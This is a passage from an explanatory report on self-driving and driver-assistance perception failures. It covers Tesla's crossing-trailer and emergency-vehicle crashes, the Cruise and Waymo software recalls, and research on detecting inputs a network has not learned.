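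The training data gives a reason to expect the failure at Williston with a trailer of any colour. Poor contrast between the white trailer and the bright sky, a popular explanation of the crash, may have made the failure more likely. Nobody can check this against the car's own pictures, because the images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

The car's camera may have detected the trailer at Williston, although the NTSB concluded that the system did not detect the truck "either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object". The NTSB based this conclusion on 53 recorded variables, such as speed, steering angle and the distance to a vehicle ahead. Such a log would show a target that the software had accepted, but might not show a weak detection that it had discarded.

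After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck", which suggests that it detected the truck some of the time. This is the company's own account. Only Tesla had the software to read the Williston car's data, and the NTSB complained after that crash that nobody could analyse such data independently.

Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track in 2016, and both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA then asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said its emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic. An industry research project had found in 2011 that braking systems usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all. The researchers also warned that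 making the systems respond to such targets could increase false braking.

### Why the radar did not fill the gap

Both cars had a forward radar, and a trailer is a large metal object. But car radar relies heavily on speed to separate vehicles from the background, and a crossing trailer has almost no speed in the direction the radar measures.

A radar measures how fast an object is approaching along the line between them. For a car moving at speed V, and an object crossing at right angles to the road at speed u, the closing speed is roughly

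V cos θ ± u sin θ,

where θ is the object's angle from straight ahead. The sign depends on whether the object is moving towards the car's path or away from it. Directly ahead, θ is zero and the truck's own movement disappears from the measurement. Even 5 degrees to one side, a truck crossing at 11 mph changes the closing speed by only 1 mph. To a radar on a car doing 69 mph, the trailer therefore looks almost the same as a road sign or a bridge.

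Those fixed objects return echoes throughout every trip, and a simple radar can measure direction too imprecisely to distinguish a sign above the road from an obstacle on it. Engineers therefore commonly discount echoes from anything that appears stationary, unless another sensor confirms that it is in the way. NHTSA says that the Tesla's radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and that the classification software was designed to avoid unnecessary braking.

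According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the Williston car could brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle. The radar also had to detect the object. The gap in the training data doesn't fully explain the crash, because this fallback did not depend on recognising a truck. The fallback could still fail if the camera detected no object or if the software had already discarded the radar echo.

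Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, as waiting for two alarms in a row does, but it also causes more misses. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of ordinary cars ahead and their misses are independent, both detect 98 per cent of them, so the rule adds few misses. But if each sensor detects a side-on trailer only half the time, both detect it in only a quarter of checks. In Delray Beach, according to Tesla, the camera and radar never agreed on the truck.

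### How far a trailer resembles a train

A boxcar crossing the road looks a lot like a trailer to a camera. Both are long, flat-sided boxes that extend beyond the lane, with no rear lamps facing the car and often a gap underneath. Both move across the car's path, so its radar measures little or none of their speed. A system that recognised only the rear ends of vehicles would probably have trouble with either.

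They differ more in how they behave and in what surrounds them.

| | Crossing trailer | Crossing train |
|---|---|---|
| Other visible parts | Usually a cab at one end and wheels near the other | Often only a row of similar wagons |
| Time blocking the road | About 4 seconds at Delray Beach | About 90 seconds for a mile-long train at 40 mph |
| Where it can appear | Any junction or driveway | Fixed crossings, which a map can include |
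| Warning | Often none | Often lights, a barrier or a horn |
| Possible movements | May turn, stop or reverse | Stays on the rails |

A system that learned to handle crossing trucks might recognise them by the cab and expect the road to clear within seconds. Neither helps with a train once the locomotive has passed and only boxcars are in view. A system could also learn to stop for trains by relying on the red lamps and the barrier. It might then do well at every crossing that has them without having learned that a long object across the road is an obstacle. It would not have those cues where a farm driveway crosses the tracks with no lamps or barrier.

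Training data is also likely to be uneven. Trucks cross in front of cars at junctions every day, but usually while the car is waiting or moving slowly, so even a large dataset may contain few examples of trucks blocking a fast road. Trains are rarer still. The Florida crashes make it more plausible that a Tesla could miss a large object seen from the side, but they don't establish what happened near Camden, where the car was using a later system with different software.

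### New software, then fewer sensors

Tesla's first major update after Williston was version 8.0, in September 2016. Tesla promoted it as making fuller use of the radar, and NHTSA records improvements to emergency braking and cruise control. The agency also lists braking for stationary objects in the car's path among the features Tesla had added since launching Autopilot in October 2015. NHTSA doesn't explain how the radar processing changed or report any test of the new version against a crossing trailer.

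The Delray Beach crash suggests that these changes did not solve the problem. Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking still required camera and radar to agree, and that the system was not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The 2018 Model 3 had the same limitation as the Williston car, but its hardware was different, so the crash isn't a direct test of version 8.0.

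Version 8.0 also shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. At Delray Beach, the driver had switched on lane-keeping 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds. Even a warning after 15 seconds, as required by the European rule that the NTSB cited in 2017, would have come too late.

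The NTSB had recommended a simpler safeguard in 2017, which was to stop the system from working on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot to highways without cross traffic, but the software didn't enforce this limit. The road at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways within 5 miles. Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them, and NHTSA told the NTSB it had no plans to check for the safeguard.

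After Tesla removed the radar in 2021, the rule that camera and radar must agree could no longer block a correct camera detection. But a camera-only car has no second sensor to find a trailer that its network misses. The network can learn to recognize trailers from the side as well as the rear if its training data includes enough side views.

A camera system also has to estimate an object's closing speed from successive images. If a car travelling at 69 mph is 150 metres from a parked patrol car that appears 20 pixels wide, the patrol car's image grows by about 5 pixels in the next second. If the patrol car were moving ahead at 60 mph instead, its image would grow by about half a pixel. Over a tenth of a second, the difference is only about a third of a pixel. The software may therefore recognise a police car at once but need several more images to establish that it is parked.

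### Parked emergency vehicles

A parked fire engine poses some of the same problems as a crossing trailer. It is stationary, so a radar filter may discard it, and crews often park at an angle to shield people working on the road. Traffic can also hide it until an approaching car is close. At 70 mph with a two-second gap, a Tesla is 63 metres behind the car ahead. If that car swerves out of the lane 10 metres short of the fire engine, the Tesla has about 78 metres left and needs 82 to stop, even if it brakes immediately. In 2017, NHTSA had listed these "cut-outs" among the situations that the technology of the time could not handle.

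The pattern was visible by 2018. In January, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that the driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel while keeping a hand on the wheel. That May, a Tesla that police said was on Autopilot hit an empty, parked police car in Laguna Beach, according to Gajanan (2018), *Tesla in Autopilot Mode Crashes Into Parked Police Car in California*.

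Digital Trends reports that NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 765,000 cars in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. In February 2023, a Tesla driver died after hitting a fire truck that was shielding a crew on Interstate 680, according to Claims Journal (2023), but that early report doesn't establish whether Autopilot was on.

### The December 2023 recall

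In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. According to Digital Trends, the update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching lane-keeping on and off, and added checks on the driver. It also let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

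NHTSA had viewed the same issue differently in January 2017. After reviewing how Tesla planned for drivers who might be distracted or fall asleep, it judged that the company had addressed the unreasonable risk from misuse. It closed the Williston case without finding a defect, largely because the system had performed as designed. The 2023 recall, like the NTSB's criticism since 2017, concerned whether the design itself was adequate.

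None of the reported changes would help a car detect a parked fire engine or a crossing trailer. The recall relied on drivers paying more attention and braking when the software did not. This is reasonable for a Level 2 system and would have helped in both Florida crashes if it had worked. But a driver who is already looking away when the hazard appears needs an alert within a second or two, and the remedy could provide one only if it detected inattention that quickly.

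NHTSA doubted the remedy within months and opened a recall query in April 2024, citing its own tests of updated cars and crashes that happened after cars had received the update. Those crashes show that the update did not prevent every such collision, but judging whether the crash rate fell would require the miles driven before and after the update. NHTSA's tests could be better evidence because the agency controlled the conditions. Digital Trends' October 2026 chronology gives no outcome for the query. If the query is still open, it passed the agency's eight-month target in December 2024.

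In June 2024, after the recall, a Tesla in Fullerton, California, hit a police car parked at the scene of a fatal crash. Police said the officer and a dispatcher riding with him saw the car coming and got out of the way, according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*. Police did not confirm which system was on, if any.

### Fairfield, October 2026

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car from behind, seriously injuring two officers inside. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had closed four lanes with cones and flares after a fatal crash about an hour earlier, and emergency vehicles were flashing their lights. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) reports that the officers have since left hospital.

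The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, told investigators that FSD was on and that he had been asleep. NDTV presents the use of FSD as fact, but other outlets attribute the claim to the driver. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* notes that CHP did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout. CHP's dashcam footage shows the approach and impact, but as Playtech's *O Tesla a intrat în plin într-o mașină de poliție* points out, it can't establish whether FSD was controlling the car.

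In the reports available by late October, no vehicle data confirmed the driver's account. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026), published a week after the crash, reported that police had not disclosed whether the car issued alerts, whether the driver responded, or what technical data they had collected.

The account is plausible. Drivers have little reason to admit they were asleep, and a car with a sleeping driver and no assistance would probably leave its lane within seconds. But he may have nodded off only moments before the impact, or have been using Autopilot instead of FSD. Drivers also have a motive to blame the car. In October 2025, a man who hit a police car in South Barrington, Illinois, said he had been asleep with Autopilot on, and Jalopnik's *Sleeping Driver Crashes Tesla Into Cop Car, Blames Autopilot Because Of Course*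 noted that this might have been a convenient lie.

A police statement that Autopilot was engaged is not conclusive without supporting data. In May 2021, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) said that Autopilot had been engaged when a Tesla hit an overturned truck near Fontana, California, killing the Tesla's driver. A day later it said that this was still unconfirmed, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*.

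If FSD was on at Fairfield, the explanation for Williston doesn't easily explain this crash, because the Tesla hit the patrol car from behind, and even the 2016 camera system had been trained to recognise vehicles from that angle. The software might have missed the car among flares and flashing lights, recognised it without determining that it was parked, or detected it and braked too late. The car's logs could help distinguish between these possibilities, and could show whether the driver monitoring was working. According to Tesla's manual, the monitoring doesn't activate in poor light.

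## A bending bus, a towed pickup, a pole and a chain: objects given the wrong properties

Driverless cars run by Cruise and Waymo have misjudged how a city bus and a towed pickup would move, and how serious hitting a utility pole would be. Waymo's cars also hit a series of chains and gates, and the company has explained those collisions less clearly. All the cars carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, and nobody was hurt.

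Both companies filed software recalls, and the filings describe the faults in more detail than anything Tesla has published about its crossing failures. But they are the companies' own accounts and are vague at some important points.

### The bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was behind an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus left a stop. When the bus pulled into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, which describes the damage as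 minor, although Claims Journal (2023) describes it as moderate.

A car should usually keep track of things it can no longer see, because a child who walks behind a parked van may come out on the other side. Uber's software in Tempe made the opposite mistake when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions. Cruise's software kept track of the front of the bus after it was hidden, but gave its forecast for the front more weight than its measurements of the rear, which was directly ahead. Since the two sections are joined, a slowing rear is strong evidence that the front is slowing too. The software used the joint to predict how the rear would move, but apparently didn't use its measurements of the rear to correct its forecast for the front.

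Unlike the Tesla in Williston, the Cruise car had correctly classified the vehicle in front of it. A simpler system that treated the bus as one rigid box would not have tried to predict the motion of a front section it couldn't see, and it would probably have braked when the bus slowed.

A small delay can decide the outcome at close range. Suppose the car and the bus are both doing 20 mph, 10 metres apart, and the bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the car starts braking at 6 metres per second squared two seconds later, it comes no closer than 4 metres. If it starts three seconds later, it hits the bus at a closing speed of about 12 mph. (These distances and delays are invented, because Cruise published neither.)

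Cruise updated all 300 affected systems on 25 March, two days after the crash, but did not describe the software changes. In its blog post, it called the problem exceptionally rare, citing over 1 million driverless miles without another such collision. But the faulty code was released on 12 January, so only miles driven in the ten weeks after that could have revealed it. Cruise also cited simulations in which similar collisions were extremely unlikely, which is better evidence, but it gave no numbers.

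### The pickup that never straightened

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane. The pickup hung at an angle, partly in the lane to the right. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how the front left side of a Waymo car hit the pickup as the car approached from behind in that lane. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

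A towed vehicle normally straightens out behind whatever is pulling it. If its wheels point straight along its body and it starts at a fairly small angle φ₀ to the tow truck, then after the truck has driven a distance s in a straight line, the angle is roughly

φ(s) = φ₀ exp(−s/L),

where L is the distance from the hook to the wheels on the road. With L at 4 metres, an angle of 20 degrees shrinks to 1 degree within 12 metres. Software that expects a crooked trailer to swing back into line will therefore nearly always be right.

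In Phoenix, the pickup's trailing wheels had what Waymo calls a significant steer angle. These were presumably its front wheels, since it was travelling backwards. If the trailing wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the towed vehicle settles at 20 degrees to the tow truck, and those wheels run about 1.4 metres to one side of the truck's path for as long as the truck drives straight.

In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said a "persistent orientation mismatch" made its software predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. It did not publish the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck, which would explain why Waymo stressed in the filing that the angle was persistent. Or it may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction of its long axis. At 10 metres per second and an angle of 20 degrees, that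 would move the pickup more than 3 metres to the left every second. Under either prediction, the pickup would soon have left the Waymo car's lane, but it actually stayed there.

Although the damage was minor, the second collision matters because two hits within minutes suggest that a Waymo car that encountered the tow truck was likely to hit it, though others may have passed it safely. Waymo called the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles exceptionally low, which is believable, but the collision rate also depends on the chance of a collision in each encounter. Every Waymo car with that software had the same weakness, and nothing from the first collision protected the second car.

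Waymo began updating the 444 affected vehicles on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. It has not said whether it changed the motion forecast or made its cars keep further away from towed vehicles.

The update did not fix every problem with towed objects. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists a video of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree on 13 May 2024, also in Phoenix. This was probably a different fault, because trees are expected to stay still and a towed tree moves, whatever its angle. NHTSA asked how the system handled normally stationary objects that it detects as moving in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent the following month.

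### A low damage score for a pole

On 21 May, eight days after that video, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The pole stood in the roadway, according to ABC17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars to make them less likely to drive into*. Gizmodo put the car's speed at 8 mph. A car braking from that speed can stop in about a metre, so detection range was not the problem.

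Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. A planner needs something like it, because a car that avoided all contact would stop for plastic bags, drifting leaves and long grass.

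A simple version of such a planner would avoid an object only if

P × D > C,

where P is the probability that the object is really there, D is the damage from hitting it, and C is the cost of stopping or steering around it. Suppose C is 5 and a pole's true D is 100. The planner then avoids the pole even if P is only 0.1. If the software wrongly sets D at 1, the planner drives on even when P is 1. The detection can be perfect and the car will still hit the pole. Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated, but a low damage score could defeat a good detection in much the same way.

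The four conditions also explain how the fault could last so long in software that dated back to March 2022. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb, and a car that stays off the kerb avoids the pole without needing a damage score. Waymo's cars must have passed poles constantly without hitting them, but many of those passes tested only the car's ability to stay on the road.

Waymo installed new software on all 672 vehicles between 29 May and 3 June to improve their response to poles, and by 6 June every vehicle also had a map with hard edges around such objects. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) disputes that the map was at fault, arguing that it correctly marked the whole alley as drivable and that changing it is only a workaround.

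That criticism is mostly right. The map lacked the hard edge that Waymo's own specifications called for near poles. But the alley was drivable up to the pole, and a mapped edge protects the car only from poles Waymo has already mapped. To avoid a new pole, the car would depend on the software change. Because Waymo made both changes within days of each other, a later absence of pole crashes would not show which one was responsible.

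### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

The chain-and-gate recall covers a class of collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's driving system on 13 May 2024, citing 22 incidents, including 17 crashes (*ODI Resume*, 2024). Ten days later, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024.

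Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection." This wording leaves open whether the cars failed to detect some chains or detected them and drove on, so it isn't enough to identify a single faulty assumption behind all 16 collisions.

A chain is hard to detect. Suppose a lidar scans in horizontal rows 0.2 degrees apart. At 20 metres the rows are 7 centimetres apart, so a taut chain 2 centimetres thick can fall between them. A sagging chain crosses some rows but returns only a few scattered points, which the software may discard as noise. At 5 metres the rows are less than 2 centimetres apart, so at least one must hit the chain. A car travelling at 10 mph that reacts within half a second can stop in just under 4 metres, but at 20 mph it needs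 about 11 metres.

Closed gates are bigger, so it is more plausible that the car detected them but failed to respond. The software might have treated a gate as something that would open, as the barrier at a car park usually does, or relied on a map that Waymo made while the gate was open. Neither explanation appears in the filing. NHTSA did ask Waymo how it handled traffic control devices that were moved after mapping, and it defined those devices to include gates and chains on private property.

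Waymo said it was already working on updates to address these collisions when the investigation began. The main release came on 7 November 2024 and reached all 1,212 affected vehicles by 26 December. Waymo said this release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, a weaker claim than Cruise's that the bus problem would not recur. The December collision happened during the rollout, and the filing does not include that car's software version. If the car already had the November release, this is the only published test of the fix on a real barrier, and the fix did not prevent the collision.

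### Fast updates and missing test results

| Object hit | Vehicles in recall | First known collision | First release of the fix | Whole fleet updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 2 days later | 2 days later |
| Towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 9 days later | 32 days later |
| Utility pole | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 8 days later | 16 days later, including the map |
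| Chains and gates | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 23 months later | Nearly 25 months later |

The times for chains and gates are measured up to the November 2024 release, although Waymo had made smaller improvements before it. Even so, they differ greatly from the times in the other cases. Engineers could reconstruct one bus or one pickup from the car's data and change how the software handled that configuration. But chains and gates come in many forms, and making the software more sensitive to thin objects risks making the car stop for wires and twigs.

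All four filings list the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported". The explanations come from the descriptions of the defect and from blog posts. No filing gives the number of test scenarios, the standard the new software had to meet or the test results. Waymo called the pole update "fully-validated", and Cruise wrote that its testing indicated the specific issue would not recur. An attachment to the bus recall, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), repeats the form almost word for word and adds no test data.

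The two-day repair of the bus fault is the hardest to assess. Cruise said it tested and validated the update before releasing it, but according to its chronology, the company was still evaluating the update afterwards while it worked out when the fault could occur. A replay of the original crash would show that the car now brakes in time for that bus. A more useful test would vary the speeds, the gap and the moment the front of the bus disappears from view, then check how often the new software brakes for buses that are not slowing.

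Ordinary driving can't provide the missing evidence for the rarest cases. Waymo had driven over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024 and reported one such towed pickup. If that is the true rate, its fleet would have to drive about 30 million more miles to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting another, and handling one correctly would prove little. The evidence for such cases has to come from simulation or staged tests, so without those results the filing lacks nearly everything an outsider could use.

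Chains and gates are common enough on real roads that Waymo could publish a comparison of its collisions per million miles before and after the November release. This rate would be more useful than a count because Waymo's fleet was growing. In June 2024, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage, incident counts, test measures and findings, which include much of the information missing from the recall filings.

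NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and barrier recalls and its analysis of the available data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 of crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Those totals cover much more than chains and poles. The closure is some evidence that the remedies were adequate, because NHTSA had access to more information than the public, but it is not a published test of them.

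### What more sensors would have changed

An extra sensor helps only if a missing measurement caused the failure. A car with many sensors can therefore still mishandle edge cases, which is easy to overlook in the argument over whether Tesla should have kept its radar.

The rear section of the bus was directly ahead of the car and slowing, but Cruise says the car reacted to a forecast instead of to what that section was doing. A radio link reporting the front section's speed would have prevented this collision, but the same software could still have given too much weight to the next hidden object that had no radio.

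A few seconds of accurate positions would have been enough to show that the pickup's angle to the tow truck was not shrinking, even without better images, which might have shown the pickup's turned wheels. The prediction software needed to give those positions more weight than the assumption that a towed vehicle straightens.

An extra sensor could have helped with the pole only by improving the damage score, D in the formula above. A sensor that distinguished solid wood from cardboard might have done that, but one that only confirmed the pole's position would have raised P without changing D.

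Chains are the clearest case for better sensors. A lidar with finer rows, or a sharper camera, could detect a chain from further away and give the software more points, making it less likely to discard them as noise. This would not help with any gate that the car had detected but misjudged. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar problem on flooded roads, where a car might detect the water and slow down but not stop.

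These cases are a biased sample for judging the value of lidar and radar, because a collision that those sensors prevented doesn't lead to a recall. They show that a car with both can still misjudge what it has detected and hit it, but not that a camera-only car would have done as well overall. A camera-only car could have made the same errors about the bus and the pole, and it would also have had to estimate every distance from images. A fairer test would run the same recorded drives through software trained with and without lidar and radar, and count the hazards each version missed. None of the filings includes such a comparison.

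## Experiments on recognising what a network has not learned

In several of the crashes described so far, the software applied a familiar label or prediction to something that didn't fit it. Uber's test software, for example, predicted that Elaine Herzberg's bicycle would follow its lane. If a network could detect when an input lay outside what it had learned, the car might slow down or alert the driver instead. Researchers have tested many ways to do this. They nearly always use published networks and public images, so the results show what the techniques can do, but cars on sale may perform differently.

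### Why a classifier can be confident about a fox

A classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each of its labels. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidence scores:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

where fᵢ is the logit for label i. Dividing by the total makes the confidence scores add up to 1, but it also means that only the differences between logits matter. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 9, 8) both give confidence scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, although the network responded much more strongly in the second case.

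This is how the dog-and-cat classifier described earlier can label a fox a dog with high confidence. Suppose the fox gets a logit of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", because its muzzle looks more like a dog's. Softmax turns this into 99.3 per cent confidence in "dog". A real dog might get 12 and 3, which gives 99.99 per cent. The fox's "dog" logit is half the real dog's, but the resulting confidence is less than one percentage point lower.

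Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. They calculate the log-sum-exp of the logits,

log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

and call its negative the energy, so a familiar input should have low energy. The log-sum-exp is 2.4 for (2, 1, 0) and 10.4 for (10, 9, 8). It is about 6 for the fox and 12 for the dog, so a cut-off of 9 would separate them.

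Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then gave it an image from a collection of house numbers. Its softmax confidence was almost the same for the house number (0.99) as for a familiar photograph (1.0), but the log-sum-exp values were further apart, at 7.11 and 11.19. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, a softmax cut-off that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted 51 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The energy score, which is based on the log-sum-exp value, reduced that to 33 per cent.

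Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data. But ordinary training penalises only wrong softmax probabilities, which are the same for scores of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 9, 8). The network therefore doesn't have to give familiar images higher scores, though in practice it often does. A fox that happened to get scores of 12 and 3 would pass both the softmax and energy tests.

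### The main families of method

Softmax confidence and energy are output scores. They are easy to add because they work on a network that engineers have already trained, but they can use only the information that reaches the final layer.

Feature-distance methods use the internal numbers, or features, that the network computes just before its output. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common versions. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from a class's average, relative to how much they usually vary within that class. If one feature typically varies by 1 among dogs and another by 10, being 5 away from the average is suspicious only for the first feature. The other measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example, where k might be 50.

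Reconstruction methods use a second network to redraw the scene from the first network's labels. If the first network labelled a tree stump as road, the redrawn image shows road where the camera image shows a stump, and comparing the two reveals the mistake. These methods depend on distinguishing differences caused by mislabelled objects from those caused by errors in the redrawing.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. If the networks disagree about an image, the software treats the image as suspicious. But networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake, and then the software has no disagreement to detect.

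Engineers can also train a network with outlier examples, which are images of things outside its label set. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), outlier exposure teaches the network to spread its confidence evenly over all labels for such images. Liu and colleagues instead trained their network to give outliers higher energy. In their tests, the share of unfamiliar images that the network mistook for familiar ones was 33 per cent without outlier training, 8.5 per cent with outlier exposure and 3.3 per cent with energy training.

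Outlier training is limited by the choice of outliers. A network that has learned to reject a million assorted objects may still accept an object unlike all of them. If the test objects resemble the training outliers, a high score partly measures how well the network recognises kinds of object it has already seen.

### Average precision and false alarms at 95 per cent recall

Road-scene tests usually score every pixel, because the detector has to show where the unfamiliar object is. Researchers rank the pixels from most to least suspicious and compare the ranking with hand-drawn outlines of the object.

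Average precision (AP) summarises that ranking. Recall is the share of all anomalous pixels the detector has flagged, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. Suppose an image has two anomalous pixels, and the detector ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 out of 1 when the first is flagged and 2 out of 4 when the second is flagged, so AP is 75 per cent. A random ranking gets an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so an AP of 20 per cent can be nearly worthless on one benchmark and quite good on another.

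The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95) is closer to a safety requirement. In the road-scene benchmarks below, researchers lower the cut-off until the detector flags 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels, then measure what share of the ordinary pixels it also flags. Liu and colleagues also report an FPR95, but they count familiar images as the positives, so their 33 per cent is the share of outliers the detector missed.

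As with emergency stops, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses 1,960 lidar scans to test a detector that combines lidar with cameras. The scans contain about 194 million points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. A detector with an FPR95 of 1 per cent would correctly flag about 42 points per scan and wrongly flag about 990, so only about 4 per cent of the points it flagged would belong to an unfamiliar object.

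### Unexpected objects on public benchmarks

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the most widely used tests, for networks that have learned the 19 categories of Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes. Its anomaly track has 100 images containing 26 types of object outside those categories, such as animals and unknown vehicles. Its obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object lying on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues withhold the correct answers so that developers can't tune their methods to them.

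The original results differed enormously between families.

| Family | Method tested in 2021 | Anomaly track: AP / FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score | Maximum softmax | 28.0% / 72.0% | 15.7% / 16.6% |
| Feature distance | Mahalanobis | 20.0% / 87.0% | 20.9% / 13.1% |
| Ensemble | Several networks | 17.7% / 91.1% | 1.1% / 77.2% |
| Reconstruction | Image resynthesis | 52.3% / 25.9% | 37.2% / 4.7% |
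| Outlier training | Maximised entropy | 85.5% / 15.0% | 85.1% / 0.8% |

About 14 per cent of the scored pixels in the anomaly track are anomalous, so the ensemble did little better than a random ranking. Outlier training scored far higher on both tracks.

Pixel scores favour large objects, so Chan and colleagues also counted how many objects each method found. The maximised-entropy method missed 136 of the 388 road obstacles, although an overlap of just over a quarter was enough to count an obstacle as found. It also marked 151 false regions. The researchers made this count at the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, which is probably stricter than the one behind the 0.8 per cent FPR95. Even so, a reader who saw only the method's pixel AP of 85 per cent would not expect it to miss about a third of the obstacles.

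Scores have since risen close to the maximum. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of 95.5 per cent and an FPR95 of 0.04 per cent on the obstacle track, where obstacles cover only about 0.12 per cent of each image and the surrounding road about 39 per cent. Given those proportions, at 95 per cent recall roughly three-quarters of the pixels flagged by the best 2021 method were false alarms, compared with about one in eight for the new method. On the anomaly track, *LARAD* (2026) reports an AP of 96.6 per cent and an FPR95 of 2.5 per cent. UNO, a 2024 method, has a slightly lower FPR95 of 2.0 per cent.

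These scores don't carry over reliably to other images. Delić and colleagues also tested several methods on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. For networks trained on Cityscapes, UNO's FPR95 for anomalies was over 92 per cent, so to detect nearly all of the unfamiliar objects it would have to flag almost everything else too. The new method's FPR95 was much lower, at 17 to 20 per cent, but its AP was only 29 to 32 per cent. Rankings can also reverse between benchmarks. On Lost & Found images from the Fishyscapes benchmark, *LARAD* reports an AP of 78 per cent for its own method and 94 per cent for an older one called PixOOD. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, PixOOD reaches only 69 per cent.

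Delić and colleagues' method measures how unusual each part of the image is, using features from two large pretrained networks. Another pretrained network, SAM3, divides the image into segments, and the software averages the scores within each segment. It also uses SAM3 to find the road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives everything in those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image. This removes many false alarms, but if SAM3 labels an obstacle as part of the road, the obstacle also gets the lowest score and the method misses it.

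Delić and colleagues' own results show a hint of this problem. On one set of small lost objects, the suppression step raised AP from 77 to 81 per cent, but it also raised FPR95 from 6.7 to 11 per cent. The ranking improved on average, but the hardest objects became harder to recover. The team considers the trade-off worthwhile because the two SAM3 steps together raised AP by 21 percentage points, though for a car the hardest 5 per cent may matter most.

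The method also takes 7.7 seconds to process one image on a powerful graphics card. In the earlier cart example, the whole system had 2.7 seconds. Engineers could use a detector this slow to search recorded drives for unusual scenes, but not to decide when to brake.

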